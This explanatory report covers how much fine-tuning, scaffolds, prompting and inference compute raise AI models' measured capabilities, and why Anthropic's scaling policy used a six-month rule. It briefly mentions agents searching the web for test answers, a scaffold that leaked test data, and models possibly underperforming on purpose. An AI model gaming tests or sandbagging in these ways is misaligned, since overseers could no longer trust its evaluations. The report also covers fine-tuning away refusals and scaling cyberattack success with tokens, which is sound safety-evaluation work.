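# Measuring how much fine-tuning and elicitation raise an AI model's capability: the missing overall metric

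## What is being measured, and why did a safety policy fall back on calendar time?

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. They answer questions, write programs and, increasingly, operate other software on a user's behalf. Companies make them in stages, starting with a single large training run that determines much of what a model can do. Further training, better instructions, added software and more time to work on a problem can each improve an existing model's performance. There is not yet one accepted number for how much these later improvements add in total.

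The lack of an overall metric matters most for safety. Developers test what a model can do to decide which safeguards it needs, but a model that fails a dangerous task in March may succeed in September when only the program around it has changed.

### How a model is made and then improved

The large first run is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. A base model given the first half of a recipe will write a plausible second half, but if asked to halve the quantities, it may continue the text with another recipe instead.

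Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of material, which changes the model's weights. A shop might fine-tune a model on a few thousand customer letters paired with the replies its best clerk wrote. Developers also fine-tune with reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want, such as correct answers to arithmetic problems that a program can check.

The other methods don't change the weights. Prompting is the wording of the request. Someone who pastes in two old cover letters and asks for a third in the same style will usually get a better letter than someone who asks for "a cover letter". A tool is something the model can use while it works, such as a calculator or web search. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in repeated steps. A model planning a holiday can then look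 up flights, note the prices, and start again if the hotel is full.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system that answered immediately gave "a sugar cube", while one that first wrote out and compared several candidates arrived at "a coffee bean".

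A post-training enhancement is any one of these techniques that raises a model's performance after pre-training. Elicitation is the broader effort to get a model to show the most it can do, using whatever combination of them works. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in pre-training.

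### Why a test result goes out of date

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed examples. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic without human help. Developers try to keep a safety margin between a model's measured score and the threshold, to allow for gains that nobody has seen yet.

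How wide that margin should be depends on how much capability the testers missed. A score depends on the prompts, tools, scaffold and compute the testers used as well as on the model, and changing just one of these can change the score a lot. CORE-Bench is a set of tasks in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper, gets the code running, and answers questions about the results. In late 2025 the team that runs its leaderboard tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and published a score of 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that about a week later the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the same model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. The team checked and found that the model scored 78% with Claude Code.

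Correcting grading errors then raised the score to 95%, but that gain had nothing to do with elicitation, so the relevant comparison is between 42% and 78%. Higher spending doesn't explain that improvement, because the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the 78% run at about $87 and the two 42% runs at about $153 and $169.

The same switch of scaffold lowered the score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, from 51% to 42%. The newer model therefore scored lower than Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent but almost twice as high with Claude Code. Kapoor does not claim to know why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's step-by-step instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few points would mean little, but a 36-point jump is much harder to attribute to chance. A policy that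 had relied on the first score would have been badly wrong within days.

### From three months to six

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in Effective Compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective Compute expresses a model's performance as a multiple of a baseline model's training compute. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning, tools and the like.

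Version 1.0 also set a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic designed its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern, and chose six because it was larger than the fourfold testing interval. In the worst case, a model tests just under the warning level, at about one sixth of the level of concern, and then grows fourfold before its next test. That puts it at two thirds of the level of concern, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else, including better prompts and scaffolds.

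Anthropic's safety policy also set a cost limit. It counted a model as dangerous if the model could gain a dangerous ability through additional post-training that cost less than 1% as much as its total training. This covered the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. Anthropic conceded that techniques invented later still posed a small risk, because their significance was hard to estimate.

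Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) replaced most of this. Anthropic would now run a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met that standard if its Effective Compute had risen fourfold, a threshold kept from before, or if "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because, it wrote, "we do not yet have a metric" to estimate the impact of these methods more precisely. Both conditions stayed in place through version 2.2 (May 2025).

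Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it moved from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds that, in the first year, the company finished one set of tests three days late and in some tests left out standard elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason in steps or drawing several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Its argument for a longer interval is fair, since a rushed test with weak elicitation can mislead more than a late one, but it concerns the testers' workload. None of the stated reasons addresses how fast elicitation was improving, which the fixed interval was a proxy for.

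Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure at the same time. It wrote that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

Outside readers noticed the loosening. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted online when version 2.0 appeared, accepts six months as adequate for now, but less so once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster. It also objects that Anthropic promised preliminary assessments only "routinely". If that meant every two months, a check at five and a half months would find that no comprehensive assessment was due yet, and the next check would come at seven and a half. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already meant a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The critic also pointed to the company's own report on Claude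 3, in which the testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". The employee agreed that the under-elicitation was significant, but said the model had been far enough below the thresholds for the risk to be low. That may well have been right in 2024, but the defence weakens as models become more capable.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, shows the rule at work. The company released this model in August 2025 as an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4, which it had assessed in May. It found that neither condition applied, so the policy required no new tests, though it ran some automated ones voluntarily. For the second condition, the date was enough to settle the matter. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again, and version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, according to the trade-press article *Anthropic revises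 AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*.)

### What the footnotes concede

Most of what Anthropic had to say about the missing metric is in footnotes 3 to 7 of version 2.2.

Under the definition of Effective Compute in footnote 3, a K-fold increase means that a pre-trained model has improved on the relevant tasks by as much as the baseline model would have if its training compute had grown by a factor of K. If P(C) is the score that the baseline recipe reaches with training compute C, and C₀ is the compute used to train the baseline model, then a new model with score s has the value of K for which P(K × C₀) = s. For example, K is 4 if the baseline recipe would have needed four times the compute to reach the new score, whether the improvement came from more chips or a better algorithm. Anthropic planned to track K during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such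 as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure with a similar one.

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined effective compute more broadly, as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques, so in principle fine-tuning counted. But its example of a practical measure was the model's error in predicting unseen text, which a better scaffold doesn't change. By version 2.0, the definition referred only to pre-trained models, and the policy used calendar time to account for all improvements made after pre-training.

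In footnote 4, Anthropic notes that that remainder is broad and includes improved prompting and agent scaffolding as well as fine-tuning. In footnote 5, the company describes finding ways to combine such improvements "into an overall metric" as "an ongoing area of research".

Under footnote 6, a model passes only if Anthropic shows that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic takes "widely accessible" to mean within reach of a moderately resourced group, without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. The company leaves headroom in case someone modifies the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steals it in the months after testing and improves it. It adds that "estimating these future effects is very difficult given the state of research today".

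Footnote 7 describes the estimates. Before each decision, Anthropic forecasts how much widely available elicitation techniques may improve and how the model will score on the same tasks when the next round of testing begins. It calls these forecasts informal and hopes to improve them until "they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they were not yet reliable enough for that in May 2025.

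The policy does give one number for the missing quantity, in footnote 22. There Anthropic estimates that the effective scale of the leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. This estimate is the product of three factors: 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements. The first two have references, but the third is an "informal estimate". An improvement's compute-equivalent gain, one of the candidate metrics, is the growth in training compute that would match it.

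At a factor of 3 per year, post-training would add a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. The factor of 1.5 left over under version 1.0 would cover three months but not six, so the old buffer would have been too small for the new interval even if Anthropic had kept it. The estimate also affects a threshold. Anthropic defined one of its danger levels for automated AI research as two years of average progress within a single year, or 35 squared, which it rounds to 1,000-fold. The same formula would give about 310 if the true post-training factor were 1.5, and close to 5,000 if it were 6. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* suggests that 3 may be too high but offers no better figure.

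### What six months can contain

Suppose a developer has a test of 100 hazardous tasks and sets its threshold at 60. In January its model solves 30. The developer does no further pre-training, so Effective Compute does not change. Here are two ways the next six months might go, with invented numbers.

| Months since the full test | Score in a slow half-year | Score in a fast half-year |
|---|---|---|
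| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 31 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | 63 |
| 6 | 33 | 71 |

In the slow version, people tidy up the prompts and the model improves little. In the fast version, the model gets a new scaffold in the second month that lets it keep notes and retry failed steps. By the fourth month someone has fine-tuned it on worked examples, and by the sixth users are giving it far more inference compute. Under the calendar rule, both models are due for testing in July. One team then spends weeks documenting a gain of three points, while the other learns that its model has been over the threshold for at least two months. Anthropic's target for finishing the tests and reaching a decision was about a month, so by then the second model would have been over the threshold for at least three months or so.

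The policy also let Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out, order a comprehensive assessment at any time, and a jump from 30 to 44 ought to prompt one. But that works only if someone reruns the hazardous tasks with the new scaffold, and the people who built the scaffold may not work for the developer. The developer should also have passed the model in January only if it expected the score to less than double by July. The policy therefore relied mainly on this forecast, which Anthropic described as informal.

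### What a usable metric must do

Each part of the policy that the calendar propped up places a demand on anything meant to replace it.

1. It must compare methods on one scale. A developer needs to know whether a month of fine-tuning did more than a new scaffold, and whether either did as much as the fourfold rise in Effective Compute that triggers a test.

2. It must cover combinations. Anthropic expected a realistic attacker to use scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and nobody can assume that gains measured separately will add up. On CORE-Bench one scaffold raised the score of one Claude model and lowered that of another.

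3. It must apply to dangerous abilities. The thresholds concern weapons and automated research, while the datasets Anthropic named for Effective Compute were in areas such as coding and science. A gain on the second kind of task is only indirect evidence about the first.

4. It must state its uncertainty. A bare "3x a year" is of little use for setting a margin, because the margin has to hold if the true figure lies at the high end of the range.

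5. It must say something about gains still to come. With a perfect record of past enhancements, Anthropic could decide when to test a model again, but it would still not know how much headroom to leave for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

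## How large are the gains when the same model is tested with different amounts of elicitation?

The most direct way to measure the gain from elicitation is to test the same pre-trained model under two setups and compare the scores. If S(M, A) is the score of model M under setup A, the gain from moving to setup B is S(M, B) − S(M, A), usually given in percentage points. The CORE-Bench jump from 42% to 78% was an accidental measurement of this kind. Researchers have made many deliberate ones, with results ranging from a loss to a gain of more than 40 points.

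### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early version of this experiment in March 2024. METR had suggested that developers keep a safety margin for improvements made after testing, and it wanted to estimate roughly how large those improvements could be.

METR tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4: the raw pre-trained model, the first public release, and the June 2023 update. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, because it could not have attributed any difference in performance to post-training alone.

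METR ran these models in four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first gave the model a short prompt and two tools, for running Bash commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. The third added tools for file editing, web browsing, images and structured reasoning. The fourth had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR made this reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the same model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

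The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. They included building small web servers, repairing broken ones, estimating quantities without internet access, and using the internet to answer hard science questions. Question answering and reasoning accounted for 61% of the weight, which METR admitted was too much, while cybersecurity accounted for 2% and AI research for 1%. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

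| Agent | Success rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all tools and reward model | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points (METR gives 26, presumably from unrounded scores). METR's own work on prompts, tools and the reward model added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the margin of error on that gain would be about 8.5 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of 16 points.

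METR also tested the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in its most elaborate scaffold. Moving up one generation, to GPT-4, raised the score on these tasks by about as much as OpenAI's post-training had. METR warned that this comparison understates the effect of elicitation, because it had developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5. With equal effort, the older model might have scored higher, which would make the gap between generations smaller relative to the elicitation gain.

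METR also gave reasons to doubt the scores. It had picked tasks it expected to be of informative difficulty for these agents, and it kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of their tasks. A test chosen this way can exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. Also, only a day or two of work had gone into the raw model's prompt, and a better one would have narrowed the 25-point gap.

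There are also reasons to expect larger gains. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which offered training on examples but not reinforcement learning. It had also not tried some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Finally, METR thought dangerous tasks might be further from what OpenAI had already optimized for, which could leave more easy improvements to make on those tasks.

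The 8 points are more relevant to a safety margin than the 25, because a developer deciding on a release would normally test a model it has already tuned. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make such a model dramatically more capable, though it expected substantial headroom to remain. Changing the scaffold can also lower scores. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, scored noticeably below METR's basic one with the same model.

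That conclusion comes from tests of an earlier kind of model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra inference compute did little to improve the performance of models from that period, and that reinforcement learning later made models better at using it. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while some recent tests allow 100 million tokens.

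### Changing only the scaffold

METR returned to the question in February 2026 because sceptics suspected that its plain scaffolds understated what the models could do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* compares those scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own products. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate actions before each step.

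METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, and Codex with Triframe, by their 50% time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

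The commercial scaffolds may have done no better because people mostly use them interactively and check in on the work, while METR's tasks have no user. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex kept ending its runs by offering further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noted at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

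This is reasonable evidence against a very large scaffold effect on METR's tasks, but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because time horizon estimates are imprecise. For another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Running two scaffolds on the same tasks should make the comparison more precise, but an improvement of a third could probably still go unnoticed.

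The differences are much larger on CORE-Bench, even after repairs to the test. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the original tasks and exploitable shortcuts in 20, and built a corrected version with 39 tasks. The ranges below are 95% intervals. OpenCode is an open-source scaffold, and the company's own scaffold is Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the two Claude models.

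| Model | CORE-Agent | Company's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51% (36–66) | 95% (83–99) | 85% (70–93) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (91–100) | 92% (80–97) | 82% (67–91) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% (67–91) | 90% (76–96) | 82% (67–91) |

Reasoning settings differ between some of these cells, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, and its scores with the two scaffolds still differ by 44 points, with intervals that don't overlap. CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, so the gain from a scaffold depends on the model. More than half of CORE-Agent's failures were wrong metrics or computations, whereas OpenCode failed most of its tasks because of timeouts and missing software.

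The row for Opus 4.5 shows that its scores in CORE-Agent and Claude Code are only three tasks apart on the corrected test. Some of the earlier 36-point jump probably came from faulty tasks that lowered one scaffold's score more than the other's, though the new test also includes ten new tasks.

Gains on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, fall in between. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that switching the scaffold changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. (The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these as percentage points.) The same article reports that one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test that uses little or no scaffold, varied between 74% and 80% with prompt wording and sampling settings. A measured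 gain of five or six points may therefore reflect only ordinary differences in setup.

Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and re-tested key models. Scores rose so much that the default graph now omits all results from before the upgrade, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one would have mistaken gains from the scaffold for progress in the models.

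The widest survey is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which covers 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 tests. It is better at exposing false gains than at measuring true ones. The team threw out the results from one scaffold for an airline customer-service test because the scaffold contained leaked test data. In other runs, agents searched the web for the test's answers instead of solving the task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, reports that the cost of a single SWE-bench task ranged from 8 cents to $32 depending on model and scaffold. It also reports that each test has only two scaffolds and 13 to 38 agents, too few for firm conclusions about scaffolds in general.

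### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A developer can also train the model towards the dangerous ability and measure how capable it becomes. The case for doing this is strongest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI did it before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model further with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, giving it a web browser for biology and a command line for cybersecurity.

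Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so a version that answers will show a large gain even if it has learned nothing new. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. An attacker would benefit from all of that improvement, but a metric of added capability should count only part of it.

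Even so, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the in-house biology tests, by a single point, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the company's danger threshold.

Training barely changed the model's performance in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking-competition challenges, then tested it on professional-level challenges they had held back. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on promising approaches, and the model had already had extensive training in working as an agent. It did not try to use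 its browser in 74% of attempts.

The team tried several other methods for the cyber tasks, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions and choosing the best of several proposed actions. None added more than four points. They estimated that with repeated attempts alone, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" threshold in either field. That seems a fair reading of the scores, and the small cyber gain is consistent with METR's tentative finding about well-tuned models. But one team ran these tests, on one model. Wallace and colleagues say they may have missed some capability, and the reasons they give include small training sets, simple scaffolds and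 harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Some of their intervals are also several points wide. The method also assumes that the model is not underperforming on purpose.

### The gain depends on where the testing stops

All of these comparisons limit how long the model may work, and a different limit can change the gain. Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising it gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. A year later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by that model's developers, found that more effort never lowered the score on eight reasoning tests and raised the same model's score on one mathematics test from 25.3% to 65.6%. In coding scaffolds, however, more effort reliably produced longer runs but improved results less consistently.

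A better approach is to record the score at every budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They ran six models on five public tests with very large token limits and let each model submit answers repeatedly. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used when the first correct answer arrived. The run's score at budget t is then

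Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the model's curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(t).

One long run thus gives a score for every smaller budget. METR had drawn its 2024 curves in a similar way, which it could do because its agents did not know their budget. An agent that knows it is about to run out of budget may rush to submit, and its score at a small budget would then differ from the curve.

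The table gives the average gain when McFadyen and colleagues went from the usual budget to their own limit. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the usual budget is the top of that range.

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
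| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The error margins on the two large gains are almost as big as the gains, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. The small gain on TerminalBench also partly depends on where the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this line of work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The two figures can both be right because most of the improvement comes before 7.3 million tokens. Someone could therefore honestly report either a large or a negligible gain from inference compute by choosing the starting point.

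The effect of elicitation is clearest in cybersecurity. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that success rose by about the same number of points each time they doubled the token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If each doubling adds the same amount, the gain is about 5.4 points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 4 million tokens would report a gain of 5 points, and one who stopped at 10 million would report 12. If the danger threshold were a 20% success rate, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, and both testers would have judged it safe.

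An attacker could afford such budgets. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposes choosing the cut-off by cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already failed. This is a sensible way to spend an evaluation budget, but a determined attacker has no reason to stop where the cost per success is lowest.

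*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on two simulated multi-step attacks when the number of tokens rose from 10 million to 100 million. AISI saw no plateau, and the operator needed no special skill to get the improvement. If performance is still rising when a test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

Newer models tend to make better use of large token budgets, so a fixed token limit can understate capability by more each year. For the best models in AISI's cyber tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would make the doubling time nearly 40% shorter. AISI has tested this most thoroughly in cybersecurity, and the pattern may not hold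 everywhere, since METR did not get more out of Claude Code with four times the tokens.

The measured gain also depends on the rules for submitting answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points when it was not. Even the lower figure counts a question as solved if any submission was correct, whether or not the model could have identified it. Splitting the same budget among ten separate runs raised the success rate on this test from 42% to 61%, again counting any success. This scoring suits hacking, where an attacker can try an exploit and see whether it works. It is less suitable for questions about laboratory work, because a user who cannot tell the right answer from nine wrong ones has gained much less.

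### Ten points are not always ten points

Even when the budget and the rules are fixed, percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains. A model that goes from 5% to 15% on a test triples its successes, while one that goes from 45% to 55% increases them by less than a quarter. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rise by a factor of about 3.4 for the first model and about 1.5 for the second.

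The measured gain also depends on how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, compares two ways of writing a 1,000-question test. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to improvements in models near that level but detects almost none in other models. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the test covers more models, but few questions help measure any one of them, so the results are noisy. The same modest improvement can therefore add 40 points on the first test and 5 on the second.

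Measured gains also depend on the test. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the same setting added 40.3 points on one mathematics test and 11.5 on a companion test, but left scores about the same on GPQA-Diamond, where the model was already near its ceiling. Scores on OpenAI's simulated networks were 0% both before and after fine-tuning, so any improvement too small to finish a network would have been missed. GPT-5.4 scored 95% in Codex on the corrected CORE-Bench, so a better scaffold could solve only two more tasks.

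METR's 2024 result also depends on the unit. OpenAI's post-training raised the score about three times as much as METR's scaffolding and reward model if gains are measured in points, and about six times as much if they are measured in log-odds. The data give no reason to prefer either ratio, because each unit assumes a different definition of equal gains.

Time horizons avoid part of this problem, because an hour of expert work has a meaning outside the test and the scale doesn't stop at 100%. But calculating one still requires tasks that the model fails. AISI knew that its limit of 2.5 million tokens on narrow cyber tasks understated what models could do. It kept the limit because it found that success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

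## Can the gain be stated as an equivalent amount of training compute?

Ten points can be a large gain on one test and a small one on another, so an overall metric needs a unit that isn't tied to any single test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes training compute. It defines an improvement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as the factor by which pre-training compute would have to increase to produce the same benefit. If a better prompt helps a model as much as five times the training compute would have, the prompt has a CEG of 5.

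### Converting points into compute

Davidson and colleagues chose compute because earlier research had found a strong relationship between training compute and a model's general ability. More pre-training tends to help with most tasks, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The unit also suits safety policy because Anthropic's Effective Compute already expresses pre-training progress as a multiple of compute. A CEG could in principle go on the same scale as the fourfold rise that triggered a new round of tests.

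The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement. The developer should have divided C between model size and data in the best possible way, so that no smaller budget would have reached p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
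4. Divide one by the other: CEG = C′/C.

The first two steps are an ordinary before-and-after comparison. The third is harder because it requires knowing how the scores of unenhanced models rise with compute. If f(C) is that curve, then C′ = f⁻¹(p*) and the CEG is f⁻¹(p*)/C. A tester who has one model and two scaffolds, as in the CORE-Bench comparisons, knows p and p* but not f, so they cannot calculate a CEG.

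Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other people's published results. These seldom included a full curve, so they often estimated only a lower bound for the CEG. To do this, they looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. When several pairs on one benchmark qualified, they normally kept the highest ratio. That makes sense if every pair gives a lower bound for the same number, but if the gain varies with model size, keeping the highest ratio means choosing the size at which the enhancement looks best.

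### Two estimates worked through

One of their lower bounds comes from a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems. Cobbe and colleagues had a GPT-3 model attempt 7,500 training problems, then fine-tuned the same model into a verifier, which predicts whether a given solution is correct. At test time the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the solution the verifier rated highest counted as the answer. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned to give correct answers.

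All the GPT-3 models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the compute ratio at 26, which fits the more exact figure of 6.7 billion parameters they use elsewhere. The smaller model outperformed the larger one, so the CEG is more than 26.

Training the verifier took very little compute. It was trained on 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens per solution, which makes 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the original training. Using it takes far more, because writing and rating 100 solutions requires about 200 times as much compute as writing one. A model 26 times smaller that does 200 times the work per problem uses nearly eight times as much inference compute as a single answer from the large model. This extra inference compute offsets much of the saving in training, but the CEG leaves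 it out.

The other estimate requires a curve of score against training compute. Lightman and colleagues (2023) noticed that an ordinary verifier learns only from whether the final answer is right, so flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck is also rewarded. They instead had people judge about 800,000 individual reasoning steps. This process-based feedback raised the score by about 8 points over an ordinary verifier. A model pre-trained with roughly 200 times as much compute scored 72% with an ordinary verifier, 20 points more than the smaller model's 52%.

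Davidson and colleagues assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If a factor of 200 is worth 20 points, one point is worth a factor of 200^(1/20), or about 1.3, and 8 points are worth

CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The line is drawn through two models, so a small error in its slope changes the CEG a lot. If the extra compute had really added 15 points, the CEG would be 17, and if it had added 25, the CEG would be about 5.

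### What the survey found

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a CEG above 5 on some benchmark, and many had one above 20. The fine-tuning they required usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Many required no extra compute at inference, while a few multiplied inference compute by 100 or more. The table lists some of the enhancements.

| Enhancement | CEG | Fine-tuning, as share of training compute | Inference cost, as multiple |
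|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; 1, meaning no gain, on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Retrieving similar text | up to 43; almost no gain on two datasets | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark; about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning in steps) | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
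| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming test | none | 80 |
| Verifier | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
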